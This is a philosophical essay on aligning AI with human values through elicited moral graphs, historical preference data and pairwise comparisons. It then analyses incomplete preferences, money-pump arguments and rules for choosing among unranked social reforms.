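We can ask many people which of two things is better and build an order from their answers, instead of choosing standards and weights ourselves. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) does this for values with a method called Moral Graph Elicitation. The method produces a moral graph, a network of judgments that one value is wiser than another, which developers could use to train a language model. Anyone can inspect the graph because it records judgments people have already made, whereas coherent extrapolated volition leaves the AI to work out what wiser people would want.

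### From an interview to a graph

Each participant first picks one of three questions someone might ask ChatGPT. In one, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what she should do. In another, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old do his homework. In the third, someone asks what weapons the rioters of January 6th used. The participant then explains to a chatbot built on GPT-4 how ChatGPT should respond.

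The chatbot tries to find the value behind the participant's opinion. Klingefjord and colleagues define a value as a criterion that people use in making choices and care about as more than a means to something else. Someone choosing a restaurant for dinner with an old friend may check that it is open and that it suits an intimate conversation, but only the second criterion is a value. If a participant offers a slogan, the chatbot asks about a choice they have made and what they paid attention to. It then writes a values card, which has a title and a short list of things to attend to. Under the card "Igniting Curiosity", for example, ChatGPT should look for signs of real curiosity and for chances to guide people towards their passions. GPT-4 merges cards that would direct attention to the same things.

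GPT-4 then looks for pairs of values in which one might improve on the other, and writes a story about someone who moved from one to the other. In one story, the narrator relies on discipline and ends up exhausted. After a conversation about astronomy, the narrator spends hours learning about it without needing discipline, and concludes that curiosity works better. Each participant reads three such stories and says whether the person became wiser, answering yes, no or not sure.

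One value is "wiser" than another in a given context if someone who learns to choose by the first no longer needs the second. This definition comes partly from Charles Taylor's account of moves between views. The second value can become unnecessary because the first clarifies what mattered about it or balances it with other concerns. If most voters agree that the person became wiser, the graph gets an arrow from the old value to the new one, labelled with a context such as "when motivation is an issue".

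### The trial

OpenAI funded a trial with 500 Americans, recruited to match the US population by age, sex and political affiliation. The median participant took 15 minutes, and 97% ended up with a values card. After merging, the graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. It contained one small cycle, and Klingefjord and colleagues ignored the arrows in that cycle when ranking values. In about 4% of cases they found a conflict that no further value could resolve, and left it without a recommendation. According to an earlier report on the trial, the Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, 71 potential arrows had enough votes to consider, and the researchers dropped only two of them because participants disagreed about the direction.

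Klingefjord and colleagues report that 89% of participants called the graph fair, but each participant judged only whether their own value had ended up in a fair position, after seeing it alongside one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe the 89% as the share of people with a "less wise" value who endorsed the winning value ahead of their own. That is a much stronger claim, because people can accept a result as fair and still disagree with it, as losing voters often do. The weaker description is safer to rely on. The Meaning Alignment Institute also points out that participants were judging only the process, since nobody had used a model trained on the graph, and it expects satisfaction to fall once the graph has real consequences.

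Some of the agreement in the graph may also exist because the interviews left out what people disagree about. In one interview, a participant said that abortion is murder and that the girl should do what Jesus would want. The chatbot drafted a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users follow their religious beliefs. The participant objected that encouraging people to follow a false religion would violate her own, and finally accepted the card "only with fellow Christians". The chatbot thanked her for submitting it, but the card doesn't include that condition.

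The cards may also be too general. Participants saw cards from their own question and the other two, and chose the ones that would be wise to apply to their own question. They chose 38.2% of the cards from their own question and 38.3% of the others. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values carry over to new situations. But the values were meant to be specific to a context, and a card that applies equally well to a question about abortion and a question about rioters' weapons may not give much guidance on either.

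### How much does the graph rank?

With 85 values there are 85 × 84 / 2 = 3,570 pairs. The 100 arrows directly compare at most 100 of them, or 2.8%. Chains of arrows rank some further pairs, but only if the relation is transitive and all the arrows in a chain apply to the same context. The context is part of the covering consideration, so the graph is a collection of relations, one for each context.

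An arrow can be missing for several reasons. In the parenting case, participants agreed that neither igniting curiosity nor fostering a healthy family environment was the better value, because nothing showed when each should apply. Other pairs have no arrow because the votes were split, and many must have none because GPT-4 never wrote a story about them. A partial order based on the graph should record these cases separately, since more voting could add arrows between pairs that had no story but might only confirm the agreement about parenting.

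Each arrow also received few votes. If 500 people each judged three stories, they cast 1,500 votes, an average of at most 15 per arrow. If 60% of Americans would agree that a certain move makes someone wiser, a random group of 15 would still fail to produce a majority for it about one time in five.

Klingefjord and colleagues assume that the judgments are transitive. They say this seems to hold for at least one step, based on asking people about values next to their own in the graph. A direct test would take a case where voters put A above B and B above C, and ask new voters to compare A and C. We can't predict the answer from the first two votes, because if 60% of participants accept each step, as few as 20% may accept both, and those who accept only one needn't put A above C.

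Finding only one cycle is weaker evidence of consistency than it seems, because a graph with so few arrows would contain few cycles even if the arrows were random. Placing 100 arrows at random among 85 values would form about two triangles on average. One in four randomly directed triangles is a cycle, so we would expect about one three-way cycle in every two such graphs. Random arrows would also produce some longer cycles, so the result is still some evidence of consistency.

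But the consistency may come more from GPT-4 than from the participants. GPT-4 chose which values to connect and wrote each story to make the move look like a gain in wisdom. If it has a fairly stable ranking and people tend to accept a well-told story, the graph will have few cycles whatever people thought beforehand. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway participants. We could measure this by giving half of them an equally persuasive story in which someone moves from curiosity to discipline. If most people approve of both moves, their votes reflect how persuasive the stories are rather than which value they consider wiser.

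### From arrows to scores

Klingefjord and colleagues find the winning values in each context with PageRank, the method Google's founders developed to rank web pages. A value scores high if many values have arrows leading to it, especially if those values score high themselves. Every value gets a score, so PageRank also ranks all the pairs that the voters left unranked.

Here is a small example. Suppose that the cards Discipline and Rewards each have an arrow to Curiosity, and that Obedience has an arrow to Family. Nobody has compared Curiosity with Family. With the usual settings, PageRank gives these scores:

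| Value | Arrows leading to it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | 2 | 0.36 |
| Family | 1 | 0.25 |
| Discipline, Rewards, Obedience | 0 | 0.13 each |

Curiosity ranks first only because it has one more card below it than Family. If GPT-4 had merged Discipline and Rewards into a single card, Curiosity and Family would have tied. The difference in score is therefore not evidence of which of the two is wiser.

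PageRank can even contradict the votes. Suppose voters also put three new values above Curiosity, and no other arrows lead to them. PageRank splits the score Curiosity passes on among the three, so each ends up with only about two-thirds of Curiosity's score, although voters thought all of them wiser. Szpilrajn's theorem guarantees that a partial order can be extended to a complete one that keeps every original comparison, but PageRank doesn't always keep them all.

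One advantage of PageRank is that it can bring out specialised knowledge. In the abortion case, women who had considered an abortion mentioned the value "Informed Autonomy" most often. As more votes came in, it rose in the PageRank ranking but slipped slightly in a simple vote count. This is only one value in one scenario, but it suggests that people can recognise a good answer they wouldn't have given themselves. We could keep this benefit without the artificial scores by reporting only the maximal values in each context, even when there are several.

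### What the group did next

Klingefjord and colleagues did not train a model on the graph, leaving that for future work. In the grant proposal *Wise AI*, Klingefjord planned to generate training data from the same theory of moral learning, fine-tune an open-source model and have crowd workers evaluate it within four to six months. The final report on the grant said the rest of the funding had come from other sources, but gave no results.

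The Meaning Alignment Institute also hopes that a superintelligent system could add new values and arrows, which people would then check. It names three conditions for this. The AI must be unable to make arbitrary moves sound good, people must still be able to follow its reasoning, and a series of sound steps must not lead to a bizarre result. As with the forty privacy reforms, checking each step on its own can't guarantee the third condition, so people would also have to compare the end of each chain with its beginning.

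In *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), the group and many co-authors extend the project from AI models to the companies, markets and governments around them. They argue that a preference ordering can't distinguish the abolition of slavery from an arbitrary change of taste. If most people in one century prefer a society with slavery, and most people in a later century prefer one without, the two rankings show that preferences changed but give no reason to think the change was an improvement.

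This is a fair criticism of rankings that only record what people preferred. An order built from standards contains reasons, but we lose them if we keep only the ranked pairs, so we should store the reason for each comparison too. The moral graph partly does this, since every arrow has a context and a story. But GPT-4 wrote the story, and someone who voted yes may have had a different reason.

*Full-Stack Alignment* also describes how a third value can improve on two conflicting ones by determining when each should take priority. For example, when honesty and tact conflict, respect for the person you are talking to may help you decide when to be blunt. In a partial order, respect can rank above both honesty and tact while those two remain unranked relative to each other. This is a useful way to make progress despite the gap, but such a third value need not exist. The paper describes its approach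 as still mostly theoretical, and lists as an open question whether Moral Graph Elicitation can work for larger and more diverse populations.

### Nine centuries of text

A survey can only collect the judgments of living people. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use historical texts in *ProgressGym* because they worry that AI trained on present-day preferences will entrench the mistakes in them. They want AI systems to learn how moral views change, so that the systems don't impede people's moral progress.

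Qiu and colleagues collected 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022, including books, newspapers, speeches and legal documents. For each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first, they trained a smaller and a larger version of Meta's Llama 3 on that century's texts. The 18 models stand in for the people of those centuries. To compare the models' values, they asked each one about 5,100 questions and summarised the answers as 19 numbers, which cover things like loyalty, fairness and willingness to deceive.

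The task is modeled as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent acting in a world it can't observe directly. The hidden state is what people value in a given century. The AI acts by asking a question and observes the answer. One rule specifies how people's values change by the next century, and another scores the whole history. Varying these two rules produces three tasks.

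| Task | What the AI has to do | Best score | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| PG-Follow | Match the values of each century as it arrives | 7.0 | 8 |
| PG-Predict | Match the values of later centuries | 31.7 | 45 |
| PG-Coevolve | Influence simulated people without pulling them away from later values | 39.0 | 45 |

Qiu and colleagues compared methods that retrain the AI on each century's preferences with methods that extrapolate. The simplest extrapolation continues a straight line. If one century preferred the first of two answers (−1) and the next preferred the second (+1), it predicts a stronger preference for the second answer (+3) in the third century. The method that scored best on the prediction task made no predictions and followed the current century's preferences. Extrapolation did best on the third task, but only in a more complex form. Several runs failed because repeated training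 had damaged the models' ability to follow instructions. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory.

The historical models are also doubtful evidence of past values. Llama 3 was trained on modern text before any medieval documents, and another modern model had cleaned the documents and translated older English into modern English. The thirteenth-century model's answer to how God relates to the king is that in many monarchies the king "is often considered to be appointed by God", which is how a modern encyclopedia might put it. Qiu and colleagues find that the models differ little between centuries on some basic moral questions. This may mean that basic morality is stable, as they suggest, or that the training didn't change Llama's values much. If the models are all alike, an AI that never updated would also get a high score for following them. Nearly all the texts are in English, so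 even accurate models would be little evidence of moral change elsewhere.

### Does later mean better?

ProgressGym can test whether an AI follows or predicts changes in values, but it does not test whether those changes were improvements. The scoring rule for its second and third tasks favours later values, although Qiu and colleagues say that their approach is strictly value-neutral and assumes nothing about the direction of progress. For each century, the rule takes the closest match between the values being scored and those of that century or any later one, then adds up the results.

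Suppose there are only three centuries, and we measure how closely two AI systems match each of them.

| | First century | Second century | Third century | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System P | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 2.7 |
| System Q | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.9 + 0.7 + 0.6 = 2.2 |

The two systems have the same three similarities in opposite orders, but P gets the higher score because it resembles the latest century. If the third century had brought back slavery, P would still score higher. The rule treats later values as better, whatever they are. Lumer calls this the fallacy from evolution.

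A trend can also reverse. In Qiu and colleagues' data, the religious content of the texts peaks in the sixteenth century and then falls sharply, so someone extrapolating in 1600 would have predicted the opposite of what happened. Similarly, someone extrapolating from the growth of the Atlantic slave trade up to 1750 would not have predicted abolition. Qiu and colleagues add that extrapolation can't easily produce new concepts, which they think have driven much of moral progress. For example, extrapolating from earlier trends would not have produced the concept of sexual harassment before somebody thought of it.

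Historical texts could still help us test an order that we justify in some other way. Elizabeth Anderson looks for signs that people changed their norms by learning, and we may be able to tell from the texts whether a change followed new evidence or the testimony of people who had been ignored. If the historical models were more faithful, we could also give the model for 1800 a later argument for women's equality and check whether its response agrees with the argument. This would roughly test whether earlier people could have accepted our standards.

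### What forced choices hide

ProgressGym learns each century's preferences from pairs of answers, and each model has to favour one answer in every pair. Developers often train language models on similar choices made by people. Such data can make incomparable answers look equally good.

A common way to analyse the choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each option a score. The larger the difference between two scores, the more likely people are to choose the option with the higher score. If people choose each option half the time, the model gives the options equal scores, which don't show whether people are indifferent or conflicted. Flanigan and Si (2026) draw this distinction in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*. They assume that a person has several priorities, and they add up the evidence for each of two options separately. The person is indifferent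 if there is little evidence on either side, and in conflict if there is strong evidence on both sides and neither clearly outweighs the other.

Their examples come from the trolley problem, in which someone must decide whom or what a runaway trolley will hit. The numbers below are invented to show how the model works.

| Choice | Evidence for the first | Evidence for the second | Predicted choice of the first | State of mind |
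|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save 1,000 strangers or one | 0.45 | 0.05 | 98% | Decided |
| Save your mother or 1,000 strangers | 0.40 | 0.40 | 50% | Conflict |
| Save an old sandwich or a plastic bag | 0.02 | 0.02 | 50% | Indifference |

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the two amounts of evidence, so it treats the choice between your mother and 1,000 strangers exactly like the choice between the sandwich and the bag.

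We can tell these cases apart with the small-improvement test. Suppose people split evenly between reforms X and Y, and 90% of them choose X+, a slightly better version of X, over X itself. If X and Y have equal scores, the model predicts that 90% will also choose X+ over Y. If people still split evenly between X+ and Y, then X and Y were not tied. Comparing only X with Y can't reveal this, so a survey has to include all three pairs.

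We also have to give all three pairs to the same people, because pooled answers can show a gap even when every individual has a complete ranking. If half the population firmly prefers X and the other half Y, for example, a small improvement to X will change few minds. When one person shows the pattern repeatedly, we can rule out a simple tie but still can't explain the gap.

Flanigan and Si identify a second problem, which affects standards that apply to a whole pattern of decisions. Suppose someone has to assign two equal benefits to Ann and Bob, and cares mainly about equality but slightly prefers Ann because she is family. Ideally, Ann and Bob get one benefit each. But if we ask about each benefit separately, equality favours neither person, because who should get one benefit depends on who gets the other. The slight preference for family then decides both answers, and the person says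 "Ann" each time. A learner that treats the answers as independent infers that only family matters and gives Ann both benefits. Asking more questions of the same kind won't help. Comparing social changes one pair at a time could likewise miss a concern for fairness across all of them.

### Letting people answer "neither"

People often seem torn when they have to choose. Flanigan and Si re-examined interviews in which 20 people each talked through three decisions about who should receive a kidney. They found signs of indecision, such as going back and forth or saying the choice was hard, in 18 of the 20. One participant said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." Flanigan and Si also cite a kidney-allocation experiment by McElfresh and colleagues (2021), in which participants often used an option to say they were undecided, and an experiment on moral dilemmas by Rosas and colleagues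 (2019), in which many people reported feeling conflicted.

Flanigan and Si simulated people who had known priorities and had to choose even when they were undecided. When undecided, some flipped a coin, some followed their most important priority, and some favoured whichever candidate resembled them. A learner that treated every answer as a real preference misjudged the weights of the priorities by 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. Its decisions were still nearly as good as possible on average, but in the worst case its decision lost 17% to 39% of the largest amount at stake in any choice.

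The learner did much better when the simulated people could say they were undecided. In one setting, its error in the weights after 100 questions was 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 2. The error was 0.16 with forced choices, even when undecided people answered exactly as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, and 0.34 when the learner threw away the undecided answers. An undecided answer helps the learner because it shows that the evidence on the two sides is either weak or closely balanced. The advantage over forced choices disappeared only in the setting where the simulated people were undecided most often.

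Separating indifference from conflict hardly improved the learner's estimates of the weights. The distinction matters more for an order, because we need to know whether two states are equally good or unranked. The "not sure" option in Moral Graph Elicitation doesn't distinguish these cases, since people may choose it when they think two values are equally wise, when each has something the other lacks, or when they don't understand the story. Offering these as separate answers would make the graph more informative with little extra work.

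Real people may be less careful than simulated ones. Flanigan and Si warn that real people might overuse an undecided option to avoid the effort of choosing. We can check for this by including some easy pairs, such as X+ and X. Someone who answers "neither" to these probably isn't trying, and we shouldn't count that person's other undecided answers as evidence of gaps.

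## Choosing when the order does not settle the matter

A government that has to adopt one of two reforms can't answer "neither", as someone taking a survey can. Sen (1997) calls this decisional inescapability in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*. We may have to choose before we have finished judging the options, or when no amount of judging would rank them.

### Best options and unbeaten options

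Sen thinks a maximal option, one that nothing beats, is good enough for a reasoned choice even if we can't identify an optimal, or best, one. He illustrates this with Buridan's ass, which starved between two haystacks because it couldn't choose one. In *Reason and Justice*, Sen supposes that one stack probably was larger or tastier, but the ass couldn't tell which. He finds the common reading, that the ass was indifferent, too unkind, since an indifferent ass would have lost nothing by eating either stack. On Sen's reading, the ass still had a good reason to eat, because either stack was clearly better than starving. Advising it to think harder would have missed the point, because it had to decide what to do while it still didn't know which stack was better.

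In Sen's moral example, a man called Ashraf can stop only one of two terrorist attacks. One would destroy the ancient city of Nineveh without killing anyone, and the other would kill a thousand people elsewhere. Sen thinks Ashraf may reason as well as anyone could and still not rank the two. Many people would say that a thousand lives obviously matter more, so the two attacks may be comparable after all. If they are not, Ashraf can choose to prevent either attack and still judge that losing Nineveh would be better than losing the whole of Syria.

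The number of permissible options tends to grow as the order has more gaps. For example, the country discussed earlier is in state N, with 4 points each of freedom and solidarity, and can adopt reform X (7 and 5), Y (5 and 8) or Z (9 and 1). We rank the states by the weights on freedom that we admit.

| Weights admitted | Unranked pairs | Options that nothing beats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.55 | 0 | Y |
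| 0.4 to 0.65 | 2 | X and Y |
| 0.4 to 0.7 | 3 | X, Y and Z |
| 0 to 1 | 4 | X, Y and Z |

The fourth gap, between Z and N, does not make N permissible, because X and Y still beat N. A new gap makes an option permissible only if it removes the last comparison that ruled the option out. If Z were the only reform available and we admitted every weight, doing nothing would be permissible.

### The money pump

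If we may choose any option that is not worse than another available option, a series of permitted choices can leave us worse off. Suppose A+ is slightly better than A, and B is unranked against both. You have A+, and a trader offers to swap it for B. You may accept, because B is not worse than A+. The trader then offers to swap B for A, and you may accept again, because A is not worse than B. You now have A, although you could have kept A+. If A+ was A plus a dollar, you have given the trader a dollar for nothing. A society that moves from X+ to Y and then to X loses out in the same way.

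Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, uses cases like this to argue that rational preferences must be complete. He admits that the simple version doesn't force you to lose anything, because you may stop at B, having only exchanged A+ for B. But he thinks that making both swaps is irrational, so at least one of them must be a mistake. It can't be the swap of B for A, because A+ is no longer available by then and only the remaining options should matter. So the mistake must be giving up A+ for B. He also thinks that whether this swap is rational can't depend on what you actually do afterwards, so you shouldn't make it even if you would have stopped at B.

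Under the resulting rule of precaution, you shouldn't give up an option for a later choice that might leave you with something worse and can't leave you with anything better. The rule protects you from the simple pump, but Gustafsson then constructs a case in which following it works against you. Suppose A++ is better than A+, which is better than A, and B+ is better than B, but no version of A is ranked against any version of B. You have A++, and the trader makes up to four offers, stopping as soon as you accept one.

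| Offer | In exchange for A++ | What you should do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A+ | Accept, because refusing might lead to A and can't lead to anything better than A+ |
| 2 | A | Either, because refusing leads to B+, which is unranked against A |
| 3 | B+ | Accept, because refusing might lead to B and can't lead to anything better than B+ |
| 4 | B | Either, because A++ and B are unranked |

We have to read the table from the bottom up, because what you should do now depends on what you might do later. By this reasoning you must accept the first offer and end up with A+, although you could have kept A++ by refusing all four.

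The obvious reply is to refuse all four offers. Gustafsson considers someone who is certain to follow a tie-breaking rule, such as always keeping what they have. He replies that this certainty doesn't help unless it would also be irrational to break the rule when the time came. Breaking it would be irrational only if something besides the remaining options mattered. He assumes nothing else does, and his argument depends heavily on that assumption.

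### Remembering what we gave up

Elliott Thornley stresses in *There are no coherence theorems* that the conclusions of money-pump arguments aren't theorems, because they rest on substantive assumptions, and thinks a crucial one is probably false. You can drop the assumption that only the remaining options matter and adopt a rule against choosing an option worse than one you have already turned down, if you can avoid it. After giving up A+ for B, you would then refuse A. In the four-offer case, you can refuse everything and keep A++, because you would refuse B at the end if you had decided to keep what you had.

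Gustafsson would object that A+ is a sunk cost and should no longer influence you. But honouring sunk costs is a mistake because it leads people to choose something worse on account of what they have already spent. Someone who stays with B hasn't chosen anything worse, since B and A are unranked. They use the memory of A+ only to settle a choice that their values left open. This seems to me the natural reply for anyone who accepts gaps.

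Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, turns the idea into a general rule for choosing between plans. He is concerned with AI agents that are willing to be shut down, but the rule applies to any chooser. At each step, we look at the plans that are acceptable from that point on and choose one that none of the others beat at an earlier step. In the simple pump, the rule lets us plan to keep A+ or to end with B, but not to end with A. Petersen proves that no one who follows the rule will carry out a plan that is worse than another they could have followed. The proof covers uncertain outcomes and doesn't require full transitivity, only that no cycle of "at least as good as" contains a strict preference. He also shows that looking ahead without checking earlier steps isn't always enough.

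Other replies reach similar conclusions. In *Pick the sugar*, Bradley uses a choice between a scuba holiday and a safari to argue that people can have incomplete preferences and still choose rationally over time. He suggests that the link between what we prefer and what we may choose is subtler than people usually assume. In *Small amendment arguments*, Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) conclude that the small-improvement argument needn't show any problem for rational choice, and arguably shows one only if the underlying relation is complete.

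A drawback of these rules is that they make the right choice depend on the past. Suppose two countries are in state Y and could move to X, but only one of them used to be in X+. That country must refuse X and the other may accept it, although they have the same values and options. A government must also know what its predecessors turned down and why. If they gave up X+ because they misunderstood it, or if the country's values have changed since, their decision is a poor reason to rule out X today. So the rules should apply only to options that people rejected with roughly the values and information they have now.

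In the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, one reader also objects that an agent following the rule picks a plan at the start and then behaves as if its preferences were complete. Petersen replies that an agent offered A, A+ and B may pick B today and A+ tomorrow, so we can't infer from today's choice that it prefers B. He also shows that repeated choices don't close any gaps in the agent's preferences unless new options appear, and that the number of mutually unranked options then limits how far the gaps can close. The reader has a point about any single sequence of choices, since someone who saw a country choose Y and then refuse X would naturally conclude that it prefers Y.

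Even if Gustafsson is right, the moral order could still be incomplete. His argument is about what a rational person prefers, and a person could meet its requirements by adopting any complete ranking that keeps the comparisons already in the order. Szpilrajn's theorem guarantees that such rankings exist. One person could rank X above Y and another Y above X, and neither could be money-pumped. The argument gives us a reason to adopt some complete ranking when choosing, but it doesn't show which of the two states is morally better.

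### Two boxes and a dollar

Gaps also cause trouble when we don't know what our choice will bring. The philosopher Caspar Hare raised the problem in *Take the sugar* (2010). Suppose A and B are unranked, and adding a dollar to either one leaves them unranked. Someone tosses a coin to decide which item goes in the left box and which in the right, then adds a dollar to the right box. You can't see inside either box.

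| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Left box | A | B |
| Right box | B and a dollar | A and a dollar |

The simplest argument for taking the right box is that each box gives you an even chance of A or B, and the right box also gives you a dollar. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, defend this conclusion using the principle that we should prefer a gamble if it offers results we like better with the same chances.

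The opposing argument starts from what you would prefer if you could see inside the boxes. If the coin landed heads, you would be choosing between A alone and B plus a dollar, and you would have no preference. You would have none if it landed tails either. You already know that you wouldn't prefer the right box if you were fully informed, so it is hard to see why you must prefer it now.

Francis and Gustafsson answer that we can't always adopt the attitudes we would have with full information. Suppose one ticket wins a small prize on heads and another wins the same prize on tails. You know that once the coin lands you will prefer one ticket to the other, but until then you should be indifferent. People who want us to defer to our informed selves therefore need to explain why we should adopt their lack of preference but not their other attitudes.

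Ignoring any case in which neither result is better, on the grounds that only final results matter, leads to a cycle. It arises for three gambles that depend on a draw with three equally likely outcomes, where A+ is better than A, and B is unranked against both.

| | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | A+ | B | A |
| Gamble 2 | A | A+ | B |
| Gamble 3 | B | A | A+ |

Gamble 1 gives a better result than gamble 2 on draw 1, and their results on the other draws are unranked relative to each other, so gamble 1 would be preferable. By the same reasoning, gamble 2 would be preferable to gamble 3, and gamble 3 to gamble 1. Yet all three give the same chances of the same results.

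Francis and Gustafsson also have a positive argument, which uses a third item that is clearly worse than the other two. Let A be an apple, B an orange and C poison. If a fair coin decides whether you get the apple or the poison, you presumably don't care which side brings which, since the chances are the same. The same is true of the orange and the poison. They then compare four gambles on a draw with three equally likely outcomes.

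| | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Apple | Orange | Poison |
| Second | Poison | Orange | Apple |
| Third | Orange | Poison | Apple |
| Fourth | Orange | Apple | Poison |

Each row comes from the row above by exchanging the poison with one of the fruits, so you should be indifferent at every step and, by transitivity, between the first and fourth rows. Both of these rows give poison on draw 3, so they differ only in which fruit comes with draw 1 and which with draw 2. If we can ignore draws on which two gambles have the same result, you should not care which fruit goes with which side of a fair coin. Swapping the contents of Hare's two boxes therefore makes no difference, and adding a dollar afterwards makes the right box better.

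I find this convincing, because anyone who rejects it has to care which result goes with which side of the coin, even when the chances of each result stay the same. The verdict also matters for reform. Suppose a government has two programmes, each equally likely to produce a freer society or one with more solidarity. If one programme would also leave a little more money for hospitals in either case, the government should choose it, even if it can never rank the two societies.

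### Many utility functions

The standard theory of choice under risk, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s, gives each result a number called its utility. We multiply each utility by its probability, add the products and choose the option with the highest total. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that people whose preferences meet certain conditions choose as if they were maximizing this total. One condition is completeness, and another is independence, which requires that someone who prefers one prospect to a second still prefers it after we mix both with the same chance of some third result.

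In 1962 the economist Robert Aumann showed that even if we drop completeness, under some technical conditions a utility function still exists that gives the better of any two ranked prospects a higher expected utility. But we can't recover the preferences from the function, because it also gives numbers to unranked prospects. In the reform example, a weight of 0.5 gives Y a score of 6.5 and X a score of 6, although the two are unranked when we admit weights from 0.4 to 0.7.

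Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok solved this problem in 2004 by using a set of utility functions instead of one. They proved that if preferences are transitive, continuous and independent, there is a set of functions such that one prospect is at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high on every function in the set. This is the intersection order applied to gambles, so if two functions strictly disagree about two prospects, the prospects are unranked. In Hare's case, if every function in your set values the dollar, the right-hand box has the higher expected utility on all of them, and on this theory you must take it.

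The theory can also rank a gamble even when we can't rank its outcomes. For example, we could have each weight from 0.4 to 0.7 define one utility function and compare X with a coin toss between Y and Z.

| Weight on freedom | X | Y | Z | Coin toss between Y and Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 4.2 | 5.5 |
| 0.7 | 6.4 | 5.9 | 6.6 | 6.25 |

X is unranked against both Y and Z, but it is better than the coin toss at both ends of the range, and therefore at every weight in between. The toss averages 7 points of freedom, the same as X, but only 4.5 points of solidarity, compared with 5 for X.

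This conflicts with a principle that Harvey Lederman calls Negative Dominance: one prospect is better than another only if at least one of its possible results is better than at least one of the other's. In *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023), Lederman shows that people with sufficiently rich incomplete preferences can't satisfy both this principle and independence, and develops a theory that keeps the principle. In *Of marbles and matchsticks*, a further puzzle about risk leads Lederman to ask whether rationality requires complete preferences after all.

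Francis and Gustafsson reject Negative Dominance with an example much like the coin toss. You can take a job with $160,000 a year and 35 days of holiday, or take a gamble with equal chances of $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days. The gamble averages $150,000 and 30 days, so the certain job is better on both counts, even if you can't rank it against either of the gamble's two possible outcomes. That seems right when it makes sense to average the amounts. If we know only how states rank on freedom and solidarity, we can't average them, so we can no longer compare X with the coin toss.

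### How to choose among what is left

Even with a set of utility functions, we may be left with several options that no other option beats. People have proposed different ways to choose among them, and each suits some reforms better than others.

A cautious government can keep the status quo unless an alternative is better. It would never make the first swap in the money pump, so it can't lose anything that way. The policy makes most sense when a change would destroy something that nobody can restore. For example, a government can put off drilling for oil in a rain forest, but it can't give the people who live there their way of life back after moving them.

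The same caution can also block improvements. If a country can get from X to X+ only through Y, it will never reach X+, because it will refuse to move to Y, which isn't better than X. This caution also favours whoever shaped the present arrangements. But it never justifies staying in a state when a better one is available, so it doesn't justify staying in N when X or Y is available.

Picking at random is fairer when several people have claims we can't rank. If Anne, Bob and Carla each have a good claim to the flute, drawing lots gives each of them a chance. Random choice is less suitable for choosing between whole societies. When the scores are amounts we can average, a government choosing among X, Y and Z shouldn't toss a coin between Y and Z, because choosing X is better than the toss. The odds can also depend on how we count the options. If officials draft two nearly identical versions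 of Y, a lottery over all the drafts makes Y twice as likely as any other reform.

Anyone who draws lots should do it once and keep to the result. A government that tossed a coin again every year could move from X+ to Y and then to X. Its choices would also be hard to learn from. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves that someone who must choose between incomparable options will look irrational to a machine learning from their choices, because they may choose differently when the same options come up again.

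We can also narrow the range of weights. If good arguments persuade us that freedom deserves a weight of at most 0.55, Y becomes the best reform. But people may decide they want Y first and then look for reasons to adopt the weights that produce it. A government can reduce this risk by settling the weights before it knows which reform comes out best.

The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a way to reduce the options without narrowing the weights. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) describes his rule as admitting only options that are best under at least one weighted combination of our values. Suppose X isn't available, and the alternatives are Y, Z and a compromise V with 7 points of freedom and 4.4 of solidarity. Neither Y nor Z beats V at every weight from 0.4 to 0.7. But V beats Y only above 0.643 and beats Z only below 0.630, so it is never the best of the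 three, and Levi would exclude it. People who like compromises may object, but if they think very low solidarity is especially bad, they should change how they score solidarity.

If several options remain, Levi applies further values to choose among them. One such value might be security, which favours the option whose lowest score is highest. With weights from 0.4 to 0.7, the lowest scores are 5.9 for Y, 5.8 for X and 4.2 for Z, so Y wins. But if we extend the range to 0.75, Y's lowest score falls to 5.75 and X wins. A verdict that depends on whether the limit is 0.7 or 0.75 is suspect, since it is hard to imagine a decisive argument for one limit over the other.

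London and Mohseni recommend that we "refine, then maximize", which means deliberating further before we choose. They prove that, under broad conditions, we should expect to gain by pausing to clarify our values. In their example, an arborist and a baker want the same rare orange and think that any gain for one is a loss for the other. On reflection, they realise that the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker mainly wants the rind, so each can have what matters most to them.

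The gain from deliberation comes from noticing different ways to carry out an option. Suppose two reforms each seem worth 6 points, and we realise that we could carry out one of them in two ways. We expect one way to be worth 8 points and the other 4, but don't yet know which. The average is still 6, so we have no reason to change our estimate. But if deliberation will show us the better way, we can expect to end up with 8. Reformers who think they must trade freedom for solidarity may likewise find a version of the policy that sacrifices less of either.

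This is good advice when waiting does little harm, but when people are suffering in the meantime, it can be worse than tossing a coin. Suppose the choice between X and Y will matter for ten years and the correct weight on freedom is 0.4. Tossing a coin now gives an expected total of 63 points. If the government stays in N for two years while it finds out that Y is better, then adopts Y for eight, the total is 62.4. At every other weight up to 0.7, the two-year inquiry falls further short of the coin toss. A one-year inquiry would be worthwhile at 0.4, with a total of 65.2. If the government could easily switch between reforms later, it should adopt one now and keep deliberating.

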